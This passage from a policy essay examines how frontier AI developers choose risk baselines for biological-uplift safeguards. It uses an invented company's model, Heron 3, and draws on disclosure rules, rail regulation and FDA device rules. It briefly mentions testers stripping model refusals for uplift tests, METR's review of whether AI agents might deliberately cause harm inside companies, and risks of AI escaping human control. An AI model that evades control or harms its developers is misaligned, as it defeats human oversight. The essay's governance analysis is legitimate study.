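| Decision it supports | Heron 3 does not need Northlake's strictest safeguards before release |
| Date of the baseline | 1 October 2026 |
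| Tools and models included | Internet search, published protocols, Northlake's own Heron 2, and the three most capable downloadable models; no closed models from rivals, because Northlake could not test them without safeguards |
| Safeguards during the test | Testers removed refusals from all the models, including Heron 3 |
| Result | Volunteers got 58% of steps right with the baseline tools and 61% with Heron 3, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval: −6 to 12) |
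| Result under an alternative baseline | With the best tools of December 2023, volunteers got 31% right, a difference of 30 points; on this comparison Heron 3 *would* need the strictest safeguards |
| Change since the last report | The April report on Heron 2 used a baseline dated 1 January 2026, with which volunteers got 49% right; Heron 2 added 6 points to that baseline, and Heron 3 would add 12 |

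Volunteers did better with Heron 3 (61%) than with Heron 2 (55%), but Heron 3 added only 3 points to its baseline where Heron 2 added 6, because the baseline rose by 9 points in nine months. Someone who saw only the main result of each report would conclude that Heron 3 is safer. Northlake's confidence interval also does not rule out that Heron 3 adds as much as 12 points even to the October baseline, so "little extra help" is a stronger claim than its experiment supports.

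Precise baselines would also let outsiders detect risk creep. In the earlier example, five models each added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If every developer named the exact model it used as its baseline, a reader could link the five reports and find that the chance had risen by 1.5 points, even though no report contained that figure. If the developers had written only "existing tools", the reader could not tell whether the five increases followed one another or overlapped. However, the accuracy of the total depends on how comparable the tests are, and small errors in each comparison could add up to a large one.

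### Vague, flattering and expensive disclosures

Companies could comply with a disclosure rule while writing little of substance. US listed companies already must describe their main risks in annual filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that many of the AI disclosures in these filings were generic or lacked detail on how the company would reduce the risk. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, but lawyers at an AI developer would have similar reasons to prefer vague wording. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has acknowledged a risk will find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

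Boilerplate is easiest to write when a rule requires a "description". A rule could instead require a date, a list of models and two test results. Standard phrases can't easily replace these, and a blank field would be obvious. Companies would still justify their choice of baseline in prose, and some would surely reuse the same paragraph every year, but readers who had the date and the figures would not need most of it.

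Flattering baselines are harder to deal with, because a company can choose one openly and describe it exactly. The requirement to report an alternative result helps only if the alternative is unflattering. Northlake could compare Heron 3 with the models downloadable in October and then, as its "alternative", with those downloadable in September, and truthfully report a small difference both times.

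Banks have gamed the Basel rules in a similar way. These international standards tie the capital a bank must hold to the riskiness of its assets, so banks that could estimate this riskiness with their own models had an incentive to choose models that gave low results. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the reforms that followed. For its own AI risk measures, it proposes standardised tables, "dual disclosure" and a right for third parties to audit the figures. The banking reforms made banks that use their own models also disclose their results under the regulator's standard method, but they went beyond disclosure by limiting how far a bank's own figure could fall below the standard one.

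For AI, this suggests that the regulator should choose the alternative baseline and leave the main one to the developer. The developer would keep its preferred comparison, and readers would also get one figure based on a baseline the developer had not chosen. This rule is better than disclosure alone, but it loses part of disclosure's appeal because the regulator would have to choose a baseline, if only for reporting.

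The cost depends mainly on that extra result. Writing down a baseline takes an afternoon. Running an experiment with a third group of volunteers, who have only the tools available in 2023, means recruiting 50% more people than a study with two groups of the same size. This is a minor expense for a large developer. A small one might use automated tests instead, or state that it has no alternative result and explain why. Developers could also avoid some duplicate reporting. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for reports on companies' internal use of AI that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. If regulators agreed on fields for the baseline, developers could fill them in once and send the same answers to each authority.

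Smaller companies seem to disclose less about AI risk when the rules leave room. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) studied company annual reports and found that 70.9% of the 2025 reports on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI, and 46.9% mentioned it as a risk. On AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, only 36.8% mentioned AI, and the drop from the Main Market was steepest for mentions of risk. Differences in AI use may explain part of the gap, but they can't fully explain low disclosure. Data infrastructure companies had the lowest rate of AI risk disclosure of any critical infrastructure sector, although 55% of their reports described adopting AI.

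California's exemption for developers with lower revenue makes sense for most paperwork but works poorly for baselines, because a small developer can release a downloadable model that becomes part of everyone else's baseline. The regulator would particularly want to know about that model. A short form covering the date, the comparison and the main result would provide that information with little effort from small developers.

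### Public reports and confidential ones

Publishing everything could help attackers. Northlake included "the three most capable downloadable models", but the specimen does not name them. If it named them and gave their scores, a novice looking for help with a pathogen would know which model to download. Test details that show which steps people find hard could also help attackers.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the baseline. A company may have good reasons to hide how it trained a model or how its filters work, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that the company compares its models with the tools of 2023. The competitor might learn something from the test results, but companies already publish many of those to advertise their models.

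Confidential reports to a regulator can include names, scores and weaknesses in safeguards. A regulator that receives them from every developer can also compare them, and might notice that five companies had each counted another's latest release as part of the existing risk. But the regulator has to do all the checking. If it lacks the staff, or raises its concerns only in private talks, outside experts cannot make up for these failings. Researchers who test the models in question are often best placed to notice that a baseline is outdated, but they would not see the reports.

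Confidential access also depends on the companies that control it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. It gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released. The public got findings from an independent evaluator that had seen much more than outsiders normally do, but readers cannot know what the companies declined to release. Such access can also lapse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators only days after withholding early access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, and argues that a regulator should not have to rely on a company's good faith.

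Publication and confidential reporting work best for different parts of the same disclosure. The date, the general description of the tools, the decision and the size of the difference are rarely dangerous to publish. The developer could give the names of the most harmful downloadable models and the detailed scores only to the regulator, and note in the public version that it has withheld them. If only one downloadable model is near the frontier, even a general description identifies it. But a company can nearly always publish whether its baseline includes other companies' models, and most of the confusion about baselines is about this point.

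### How outsiders score the published frameworks

Outside organisations have been grading developers' documents for some time, so there is already evidence about the quality of their disclosures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the reviewers published a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

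Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would have reached 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They take this as a sign that much better frameworks are feasible now. That is plausible for each practice alone, since at least one company has committed to it, but no company has yet shown that it can carry out all of them together.

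Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, a disclosed baseline is less useful. Readers of the Heron 3 report learn that the model adds 3 points, or 30, but not how large an increase would be unacceptable. The study also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had adapted sensibly or backed away from a commitment. This supports requiring developers to report changes to their baselines.

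The scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. Scoring also involved subjective judgement. All six authors worked at SaferAI during the research, and they built the criteria on an earlier framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. A low score therefore partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI thinks it should. The finding that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises depends much less on the scoring system.

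The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts applied absolute standards, chose their own weights and explained their grades in writing, and the institute averaged the results. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about baselines, though one covers experiments on human uplift.

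| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F | F |
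| Mistral | – | F | D- | F | F |

All nine companies did at least as well on information sharing as they did overall, and better on it than on existential safety, which covers strategies and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The domains use different indicators, so their grades are not directly comparable, but the pattern fits the suspicion that companies find it easier to be open about risk than to reduce it. Openness and risk reduction still go together to some extent. The three companies that share most have the three highest overall grades, though this is partly because information sharing counts towards the overall grade.

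### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Public grading does not appear to have produced steady improvement. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in winter 2025, one had a higher grade by summer 2026, three had the same grade and four had a lower one. This comparison is rough, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more dangerous. The companies might have done worse without being graded.

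California's law is the most direct test so far, but it is too early to judge the result. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and as of early December nobody appears to have published figures on developers' compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to start with media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Whistleblowers matter especially for baselines, because only an insider would know that staff had used a different comparison from the one in the published report. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

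The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the first four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. The new laws may have contributed to both changes, because they require frameworks and penalise companies that break their own. Competition could equally explain the weaker pledges, and the institute's index cannot separate its effect from that of the laws.

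Better evidence comes from industries with longer records. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the rule changed only where people would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. In the mines under the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked. The study indicates that the likely cause was greater awareness of the safety records rather than new information.

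This is encouraging, but mine owners had much less control over what they disclosed than AI developers would have. Government inspectors wrote the citations, and a mine owner could not redefine an injury. AI developers would report on tests they had designed, against baselines they had chosen. Catastrophic attacks are also so rare that nobody could check a developer's figures against the number of attacks in the following year.

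The best-known success story for disclosure is doubtful. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The rule seemed ideal because customers saw a single letter grade just before deciding whether to eat there. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the effect with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

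If a hygiene grade in a restaurant window had no clear effect on illness, a paragraph about baselines in a long safety report will probably not change what ordinary customers do. Any effect would more likely come from regulators, auditors, business customers and the developers' own staff. Williams and colleagues suggest that the public might turn against companies that lower their safeguards, but a gradual increase in risk is less likely to cause an immediate backlash. A series of reports with dated baselines would at least let journalists and researchers show that such an increase had happened.

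*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* attributes the practical value of banks' imperfect risk estimates to rules that force banks to make and document the estimates, tie them to concrete controls, and have outsiders review them periodically. A duty to disclose baselines provides the documentation. Illinois's audits will add an outside review from 2028, but no existing law ties the choice of baseline to a control.

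A regulator could add a mild check without prescribing the baseline a developer uses for its decision. For example, it could review a release before it goes ahead whenever the developer's own baseline and the alternative lead to opposite conclusions about safeguards. Heron 3 would trigger a review because Northlake's strictest safeguards are unnecessary on the October comparison but necessary on the 2023 one. Northlake could still defend its own comparison, but it would have to convince the regulator. The regulator would need to choose the alternative baseline, since Northlake could otherwise pick one that always agreed with its own.

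## The case for one common baseline set by rule

A regulator that chooses a second baseline for every developer's report has already begun to set a common standard. It could require the baseline only in reports, or it could also require developers to use it when they decide how strongly to protect a model. The arguments for and against a common baseline differ considerably between these two options.

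### Three degrees of standardisation

The mildest rule would standardise only the vocabulary. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks tend to leave their definition of risk implicit. It recommends that, under future standards, developers define risk and, if they mean marginal risk, name the baseline. Existing standards also differ somewhat in how they define risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in its general standard, and as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity in its standard for medical devices. A shared vocabulary for AI would at least stop companies from using the same phrase for different baselines, as OpenAI and Meta do with "net new".

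A stronger rule would add a common reporting baseline, which developers would use alongside their own. The strongest rule would use the common baseline to determine which safeguards a model needs. The choice of baseline would matter for Northlake, the invented company from the previous section, because its model Heron 3 added 3 points over the tools available in October 2026 but 30 points over those available in December 2023.

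| What the rule fixes | What Northlake has to do | Does Heron 3 get the strictest safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Describe its October 2026 baseline in standard terms and report 3 points | No, by Northlake's own decision |
| A reporting baseline | Report 30 points over the tools of December 2023 as well | No, but readers can see that the decision depends on the baseline |
| A baseline for safeguards | Use the tools of December 2023 when choosing safeguards | Yes |

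For the strongest rule, someone has to set a baseline and also decide which safeguards each size of increase calls for. Otherwise, Northlake could accept the 2023 comparison and declare a 30-point increase tolerable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning safeguards in advance to categories based on expected harm. This would standardise the response but not the comparison, and a regulator could want to standardise both.

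A common baseline can also change over time. For example, a baseline defined as "the most capable model that anyone can download on the day of release" would be the same for every developer but could change every week. It would make two models released on the same day comparable, but it would permit as much risk creep as any other moving baseline. Most of the case for a common baseline depends on the baseline also being fixed.

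### What the calls for common practice ask for

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against set criteria and a stable baseline. AI developers instead use many different baselines and compare their models with other developers' models. The paper warns that using both practices together could hide a rise in total risk and create a false sense of safety.

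The paper leaves open how to keep measurements of risk comparable, and sensitive to risk accumulating across the industry, "given the coexistence of multiple approaches." That wording assumes that several approaches will continue, and the paper does not conclude that everyone should use one baseline. It assigns the problem to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies. Regulators are on its lists for several other problems but not for this one. The paper deliberately proposes no solutions.

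The paper also classes this problem as a shortcoming in implementation, a label it uses only where there is apparent consensus on what to do. That seems optimistic, because OpenAI and Meta disagree about which tools the comparison should include, and they would still disagree if both policies were implemented perfectly.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to asking for a common answer. It says that the question of baselines "would benefit from harmonized practices and approaches across industry", though in its executive summary it says only "may benefit". Its members could harmonise by agreement, without a law. But one of the Forum's objections to fixed baselines is that rivals could go ahead with weaker safeguards, which is an argument for a binding rule. A rule that also covered those rivals would remove much of the problem, while a voluntary agreement would do so only as long as everyone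 kept to it.

### What a common baseline would add

Suppose one developer reports that its model raises people's test scores 5 points above what they get with internet search, and another reports that its model raises scores 5 points above what people get with the best downloadable model. The second model is probably much more dangerous, although the reported figures are the same. With a common baseline the figures would differ, provided the developers also ran comparable tests. Making the tests comparable is a separate problem.

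Even if two companies used the same baseline and reported the same 5 points, one could restrict its model and the other release it freely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks also vary in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often developers evaluate their models, and how large a buffer they leave between a test result and a threshold.

A fixed common baseline would make cumulative growth in risk much easier to see. In the example of the five models, the reports would show increases of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 points over the world without AI. Readers would not have to link five reports with different starting points to work out the total increase. This works only if "risk with the model" also covers everything else on the market.

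Only the strongest rule, a law tying safeguards to a baseline of the tools available in 2023, would stop the least careful developer from setting the standard for everyone. Under that law, one company's careless release would not change what the others had to do. A shared vocabulary or a common baseline for reporting would leave in place the clauses that let companies loosen their safeguards in response to a competitor's release, though it would make the use of those clauses easier to spot.

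A rule binds only the developers a government can reach. If the carelessly released model comes from abroad, domestic developers would have to keep strict safeguards while some attackers used the foreign model instead. The substitution argument is most persuasive in this case. A government might still accept this drawback, because otherwise the protection its own companies provide would depend on the worst model released anywhere.

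### Would a fixed date go stale?

By 2030, laboratory equipment, DNA screening and software defences will all have changed, so a developer using a 2023 baseline would be comparing its model with outdated conditions.

Experience so far suggests that a developer can keep using an old baseline date for some years. In 2025, OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biological and chemical threshold, and it repeated the choice in its 2026 governance framework. A baseline meant to show how much AI has changed the risk doesn't have to describe the present.

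Once every new model exceeds a risk threshold set against a 2023 baseline, regulators can no longer use that threshold to identify the riskiest ones. They could still compare how much each model increases risk over that baseline, so a rule could set several thresholds, with stricter safeguards at each.

Scheduled revision, the usual remedy for a stale baseline, can let the permitted risk rise over time. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1%, and a rule lets AI add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the baseline. If the regulator never resets the baseline, the ceiling stays at 1.5%. If it resets the baseline to the current level of risk every two years, and developers use up the allowance each time, the risk AI has added becomes part of each new baseline. The ceiling then rises by 0.5 points at each reset, reaching 3.5% in the fifth two-year period.

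A regulator can update the baseline and still count the risk that AI has already added if it keeps the old date for AI models and revises everything else. This is harder than picking a new year because it means testing tools that never existed together, such as the chatbots of 2023 with the laboratory supplies of 2028. If the regulator does move the date for AI models, it could publish how much added risk would no longer be counted.

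Formal standards change too slowly to set the risk baseline. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* notes that ISO reviews its standards every five years, and that review periods at its sister organisation for electrical standards can range from three to twelve years. On a five-year cycle, a baseline set in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, would have stayed in force until 2027.

French rail law works around this problem by layering its rules. Boucault (2018), in *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems*, describes three layers for lines that combine trams and trains. A decree sets out the main duties, an implementing act specifies the contents of application files, and a guide explains in detail how to satisfy both. Changing the decree takes a long time and involves many departments, while the two safety authorities can edit the guide themselves. The guide is not binding, however. An AI law could similarly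 put the duty to use a common baseline in the statute and the list of tools in an annex that an agency may update. The agency would need legal authority to make that annex binding.

### One baseline or several?

Williams and colleagues point out that the right baseline may depend on the context or objective, and some risks have no natural baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* separates risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from those it creates, such as an AI system that escapes human control. It recommends measuring the increase in risk mainly for the first kind. A rule telling developers to compare every risk with "the tools of 2023" would make little sense for the second.

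The obvious reply is to set one baseline for each risk, which some companies already do. The entries below are illustrative.

| Risk | A possible common baseline | What the regulator would update |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known biological weapons | Search engines, published protocols and the AI models of 2023 | Laboratory equipment, DNA screening |
| Help with cyberattacks | Hacking tools without modern AI | Software defences, publicly known flaws |
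| Automation of AI research | The pace of research in a named year | Probably nothing |
| Loss of control | None | Not applicable |

Using separate baselines for different kinds of harm is more complicated. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* recommends that risk tiers be consistent enough for people to compare them, and it's unclear whether a "high" biological risk and a "high" cyber risk mean the same thing if they're measured against different baselines. But most decisions about safeguards concern one kind of harm at a time, so it matters far more that two companies measure biological risk in the same way than that one company's biological and cyber figures fit on a single scale.

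The empty entry for loss of control is a more serious limitation. For that risk, a regulator would have to rely on descriptions of what the model can do, or on limits on the risk itself.

### Deciding too early and deciding differently

A regulator that set the baseline in 2026 might choose badly. A baseline that included too many capable models would allow dangerous releases, and companies that had planned around it would resist a correction. One that included too few could require expensive safeguards on harmless models.

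This objection applies mainly to the strongest rule. A poor reporting baseline wastes some money and confuses some readers, but developers still base their decisions on their own comparison, and regulators learn how the common baseline works in practice. Starting with reporting is therefore sensible, although it does nothing about competitor clauses in the meantime.

Drafting a rule with the people who will use it also helps. Boucault recounts that the two French authorities began writing their guide alone but soon found questions they could not answer, especially about which documents would exist at each stage of a project, so they brought in the industry. While working out the details, the group found that parts of the planned assessment report were redundant and others inconclusive, and the transport ministry changed its order. A regulator could similarly test a draft AI baseline by asking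 several developers to apply it to models they have already released.

If the EU used a 2023 baseline and California used a 2021 baseline, a developer would need to run two comparisons. This would mostly mean extra testing for reports, but where baselines determine safeguards, the stricter one would tend to govern any model sold unchanged in both places.

Countries can reduce the duplication by accepting each other's assessments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs risk assessment for changes to railways, forbids a second assessor from reopening an earlier assessment of the same system if the system operates under the same conditions and the two assessments applied equivalent criteria for accepting risk. Mutual recognition can therefore spare companies repeated paperwork once governments agree on the substance, but it can't produce that agreement.

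### Railways

Boucault explains that French decrees apply the GAMAB principle ("globally at least as good") from the first section to both main lines and urban rail systems. The baseline for a new railway therefore gets stricter as existing railways get safer.

A builder would have an easy task if it could choose the most dangerous old line as its comparison. The EU regulation prevents this with its definition of a reference system, which is one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". The reference must also

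- still qualify for approval today in the country concerned,
- have similar functions and interfaces, and
- operate under similar operational and environmental conditions.

If the new system differs from the reference, the builder has to show that it is at least as safe, or add protections. The EU code applies much the same idea to AI through its safe reference models. Under such a test, a developer could not justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival's unprotected model, unless a regulator would approve that model too.

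The European Commission also included two provisions against creep. A company may skip the full risk process for a change it considers insignificant, but in judging this it must consider all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it also considered insignificant. When experts set aside hazards as too small to analyse, they must consider whether those hazards together stay below a defined share of the overall risk. In the five-model example, a similar provision would make the fifth developer answer for 1.5 points instead of 0.3.

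Yet rail law lets each company find its own comparison, although it standardises what counts as a good one. A company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing its system with a reference, or by estimating the risk directly. The independent assessor may not dictate the method. The company usually appoints the assessor, and may reject the assessor's conclusions if it justifies and documents its disagreement.

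Several features of railways make this work better than it would for AI. Trains run every day and accidents leave records, so there is evidence to show that a system is "proven in use". Catastrophic AI misuse is too rare to provide that evidence. If a model creates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the figure is 98%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help anyone tell the two models apart.

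The rule against ignoring small changes also assumes that one company knows the history of the system it is changing. In AI, the five steps may come from five companies, and the last may know little about the other four. Only a regulator, or some other body that sees all the reports, could add up the steps.

The word "globally" is also a problem because it suggests that a railway can be somewhat worse in one respect if improvements elsewhere keep passengers as safe overall. A model that was safer on chemical weapons and more dangerous on biological ones might pass such a test. Unlike passengers, who don't seek out the most dangerous part of a railway, attackers would look for the part of a model most useful to them.

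### Medical devices

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can go back to a device from before 1976.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain that equivalence shows only that the new device brings no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, not that the predicate was safe. Over many rounds, small differences can add up until a device hardly resembles the last one for which anyone gathered direct evidence. This problem is called predicate creep, and it is closely related to risk creep.

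Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 distinct devices under 15 FDA product codes, including codes for surgical gauze and operating tables. They take the spread of codes as evidence of creep, but this evidence is indirect because a new code shows that the technology or its use has changed, not that patients are in more danger. They also think the original robot probably underwent additional testing.

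Their account of a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, is more worrying. The implant combined three features, which the manufacturer justified by comparison with different earlier devices. It went on sale without a clinical trial and was later recalled because it shed particles. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing its model's knowledge of virology with that of one existing model and its ability to plan experiments with that of another. Each comparison might show no increase, even if no existing model had both. The comparison group in an uplift study should therefore have all the baseline tools at once.

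Long chains can also rest on very little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One, from before 1976, has 183. The FDA's public records contained no clinical data for any of the 11. For robotic surgery, an earlier study that Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite found clinical data in only 7.3% of clearances and no supporting data at all in 27.9%.

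Recalls give some idea of the consequences. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices without a recalled predicate (95% confidence interval: 3.59 to 11.40).

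According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, so a ban on recalled predicates would have caught only those cases. The higher risk may also partly reflect kinds of device that are prone to serious faults, whichever predicates they cite. Multiple ongoing recalls are still a warning sign the FDA can use. In a second study, reported by MedTech Dive, devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were significantly more likely to be recalled themselves.

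None of this shows that the 510(k) route as a whole performs badly. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 80 of 113 very serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved devices that had come through 510(k). But the route also accounted for well over 90% of authorisations from 2003 to 2007, when the FDA cleared nearly 12,000 low- and medium-risk devices through it and approved about 170 original applications and several hundred supplements through the stricter route, premarket approval. Given that share of authorisations, 71% of the recalls is not obviously a poor record.

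*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, found a lower recall rate for the comparison route. After nine years, the probability of a recall was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, it was 0.9% and 5.8%. These figures show that most devices cleared by comparison never have a serious recall, but not that comparison makes devices safer, because the stricter route handles the most dangerous devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) similarly found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, and Class I recalls for 0.3%.

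The 510(k) route is therefore useful evidence about common rules that require a comparison but let each company choose what to compare with. Such rules seem to work tolerably for ordinary products but fail with long chains of comparisons and unusual combinations. A common AI baseline with a fixed date would avoid the chains, because every developer would compare with the same starting point.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Device makers have to argue that their product is much like an old one, but frontier developers release a model because it can do more, so a strict equivalence rule would stop many AI releases. A general-purpose model also has thousands of uses, unlike a device with a stated use, so equivalence on the tested uses reveals little about the others. An AI regulator could also rely less on later corrections, because the FDA can act on a faulty device after release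 but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Who could write the definition

International standards bodies are the natural choice to write a common vocabulary, because they work by consensus and many industries already use their definitions. Some of their rules would also work well for AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* describes ISO's standard for medical devices, which lets a manufacturer draw on the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. The same condition would suit a developer that borrowed conclusions from an older model. But these bodies revise their texts too slowly to maintain a list of AI models.

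The Frontier Model Forum could move faster, and its members have the test results needed to check how a proposed baseline works in practice. But they also have an obvious interest in a lenient baseline. The six members in mid-2025 were all American companies, and a baseline they wrote for themselves would not bind the developers of most of the downloadable models that cause the problem.

In the United States, NIST could publish a dated reporting baseline as voluntary guidance, and the state laws would give it some indirect force. NIST cannot make its guidance a condition for release, and Congress is unlikely to do so soon because the White House prefers a "minimally burdensome" federal standard.

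The EU AI Office has more power, and could ask every provider for results against the same baseline. But signatories of the code of practice define their own risk tiers, so requiring safeguards based on that baseline would probably mean changing the code or the Act. The office would also need staff to keep the baseline up to date, and outside estimates suggest its planned staffing is already too low.

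The French division of labour looks more promising than leaving the whole task to any one of these bodies. The ministry issues the binding texts, the safety authorities coordinate the detailed guidance, and companies contribute their knowledge but do not make the final decisions. *General documents*, a web page from the urban transport authority STRMTG, lists a guide to demonstrating the "at least equivalent" principle. The guide's third and latest version takes account of the 2017 decree and adds standards of practice and experience from the field. For AI, the equivalent would be a law that requires a common baseline, a public agency that maintains it, and developers who must supply the test results but do not vote on the date.

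## The case for limits on total risk instead of comparisons

Even if every developer used the same baseline with a stated date, the public could face more danger than it would accept. An attack does the same damage whichever model made it slightly more likely. On this view, regulators should limit the total risk, because even a well-disclosed baseline only allows comparisons.

Part of the argument is moral. Someone who runs a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is no less to blame when a second laboratory opens with equally poor security. The second laboratory raises the chance of at least one pandemic within a year from about 11% to about 21%.

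### Three developers

The following probabilities are invented. Three developers are each trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each independently has an 80% chance of succeeding. The first such system decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that it is safe, in which case it also prevents dangerous successors, and a 90% chance that it causes a catastrophe. At least one developer succeeds unless all three fail, so the total risk is

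(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 0.8928, or 89.28%

With only two developers it would be

(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 0.864, or 86.4%

The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points. The developers are identical, so each can truthfully report adding 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. A regulator that added up the three reported figures would get 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the real risk.

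The gap is this large only because the total risk is so high. When risks are small and independent, marginal risk is a fair guide to a developer's share. If three developers each create an independent risk of 1%, as in the earlier example of loss of control, the total is 2.97% and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

The example also leaves out several things that could change the result. If similar methods made the developers always succeed or fail together, the total would be 72% however many there were, so a third would add nothing. Competition has the opposite effect. If a third competitor made everyone hurry, and the chance that the first system is safe fell from 10% to 5%, the competitor's arrival would add 7.84 points to the total.

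The most important omission is any way for the developers to make agreements. A lone developer would face a 72% chance of catastrophe, which should deter anyone who believed the figure, so all three might prefer to stop if they could trust one another. A developer that calculates its marginal risk takes the others' plans as given, but a regulator with authority over all three can stop them all and remove the whole 89.28% risk.

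### Limits stated as likelihood and severity

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Regulators in other industries often set several thresholds, permitting a lower frequency for accidents that kill more people. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, many also use two levels of risk, as the British nuclear industry does. If a risk falls between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

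The paper supports risk thresholds for AI partly because a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Thresholds for different dangers can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological risk.

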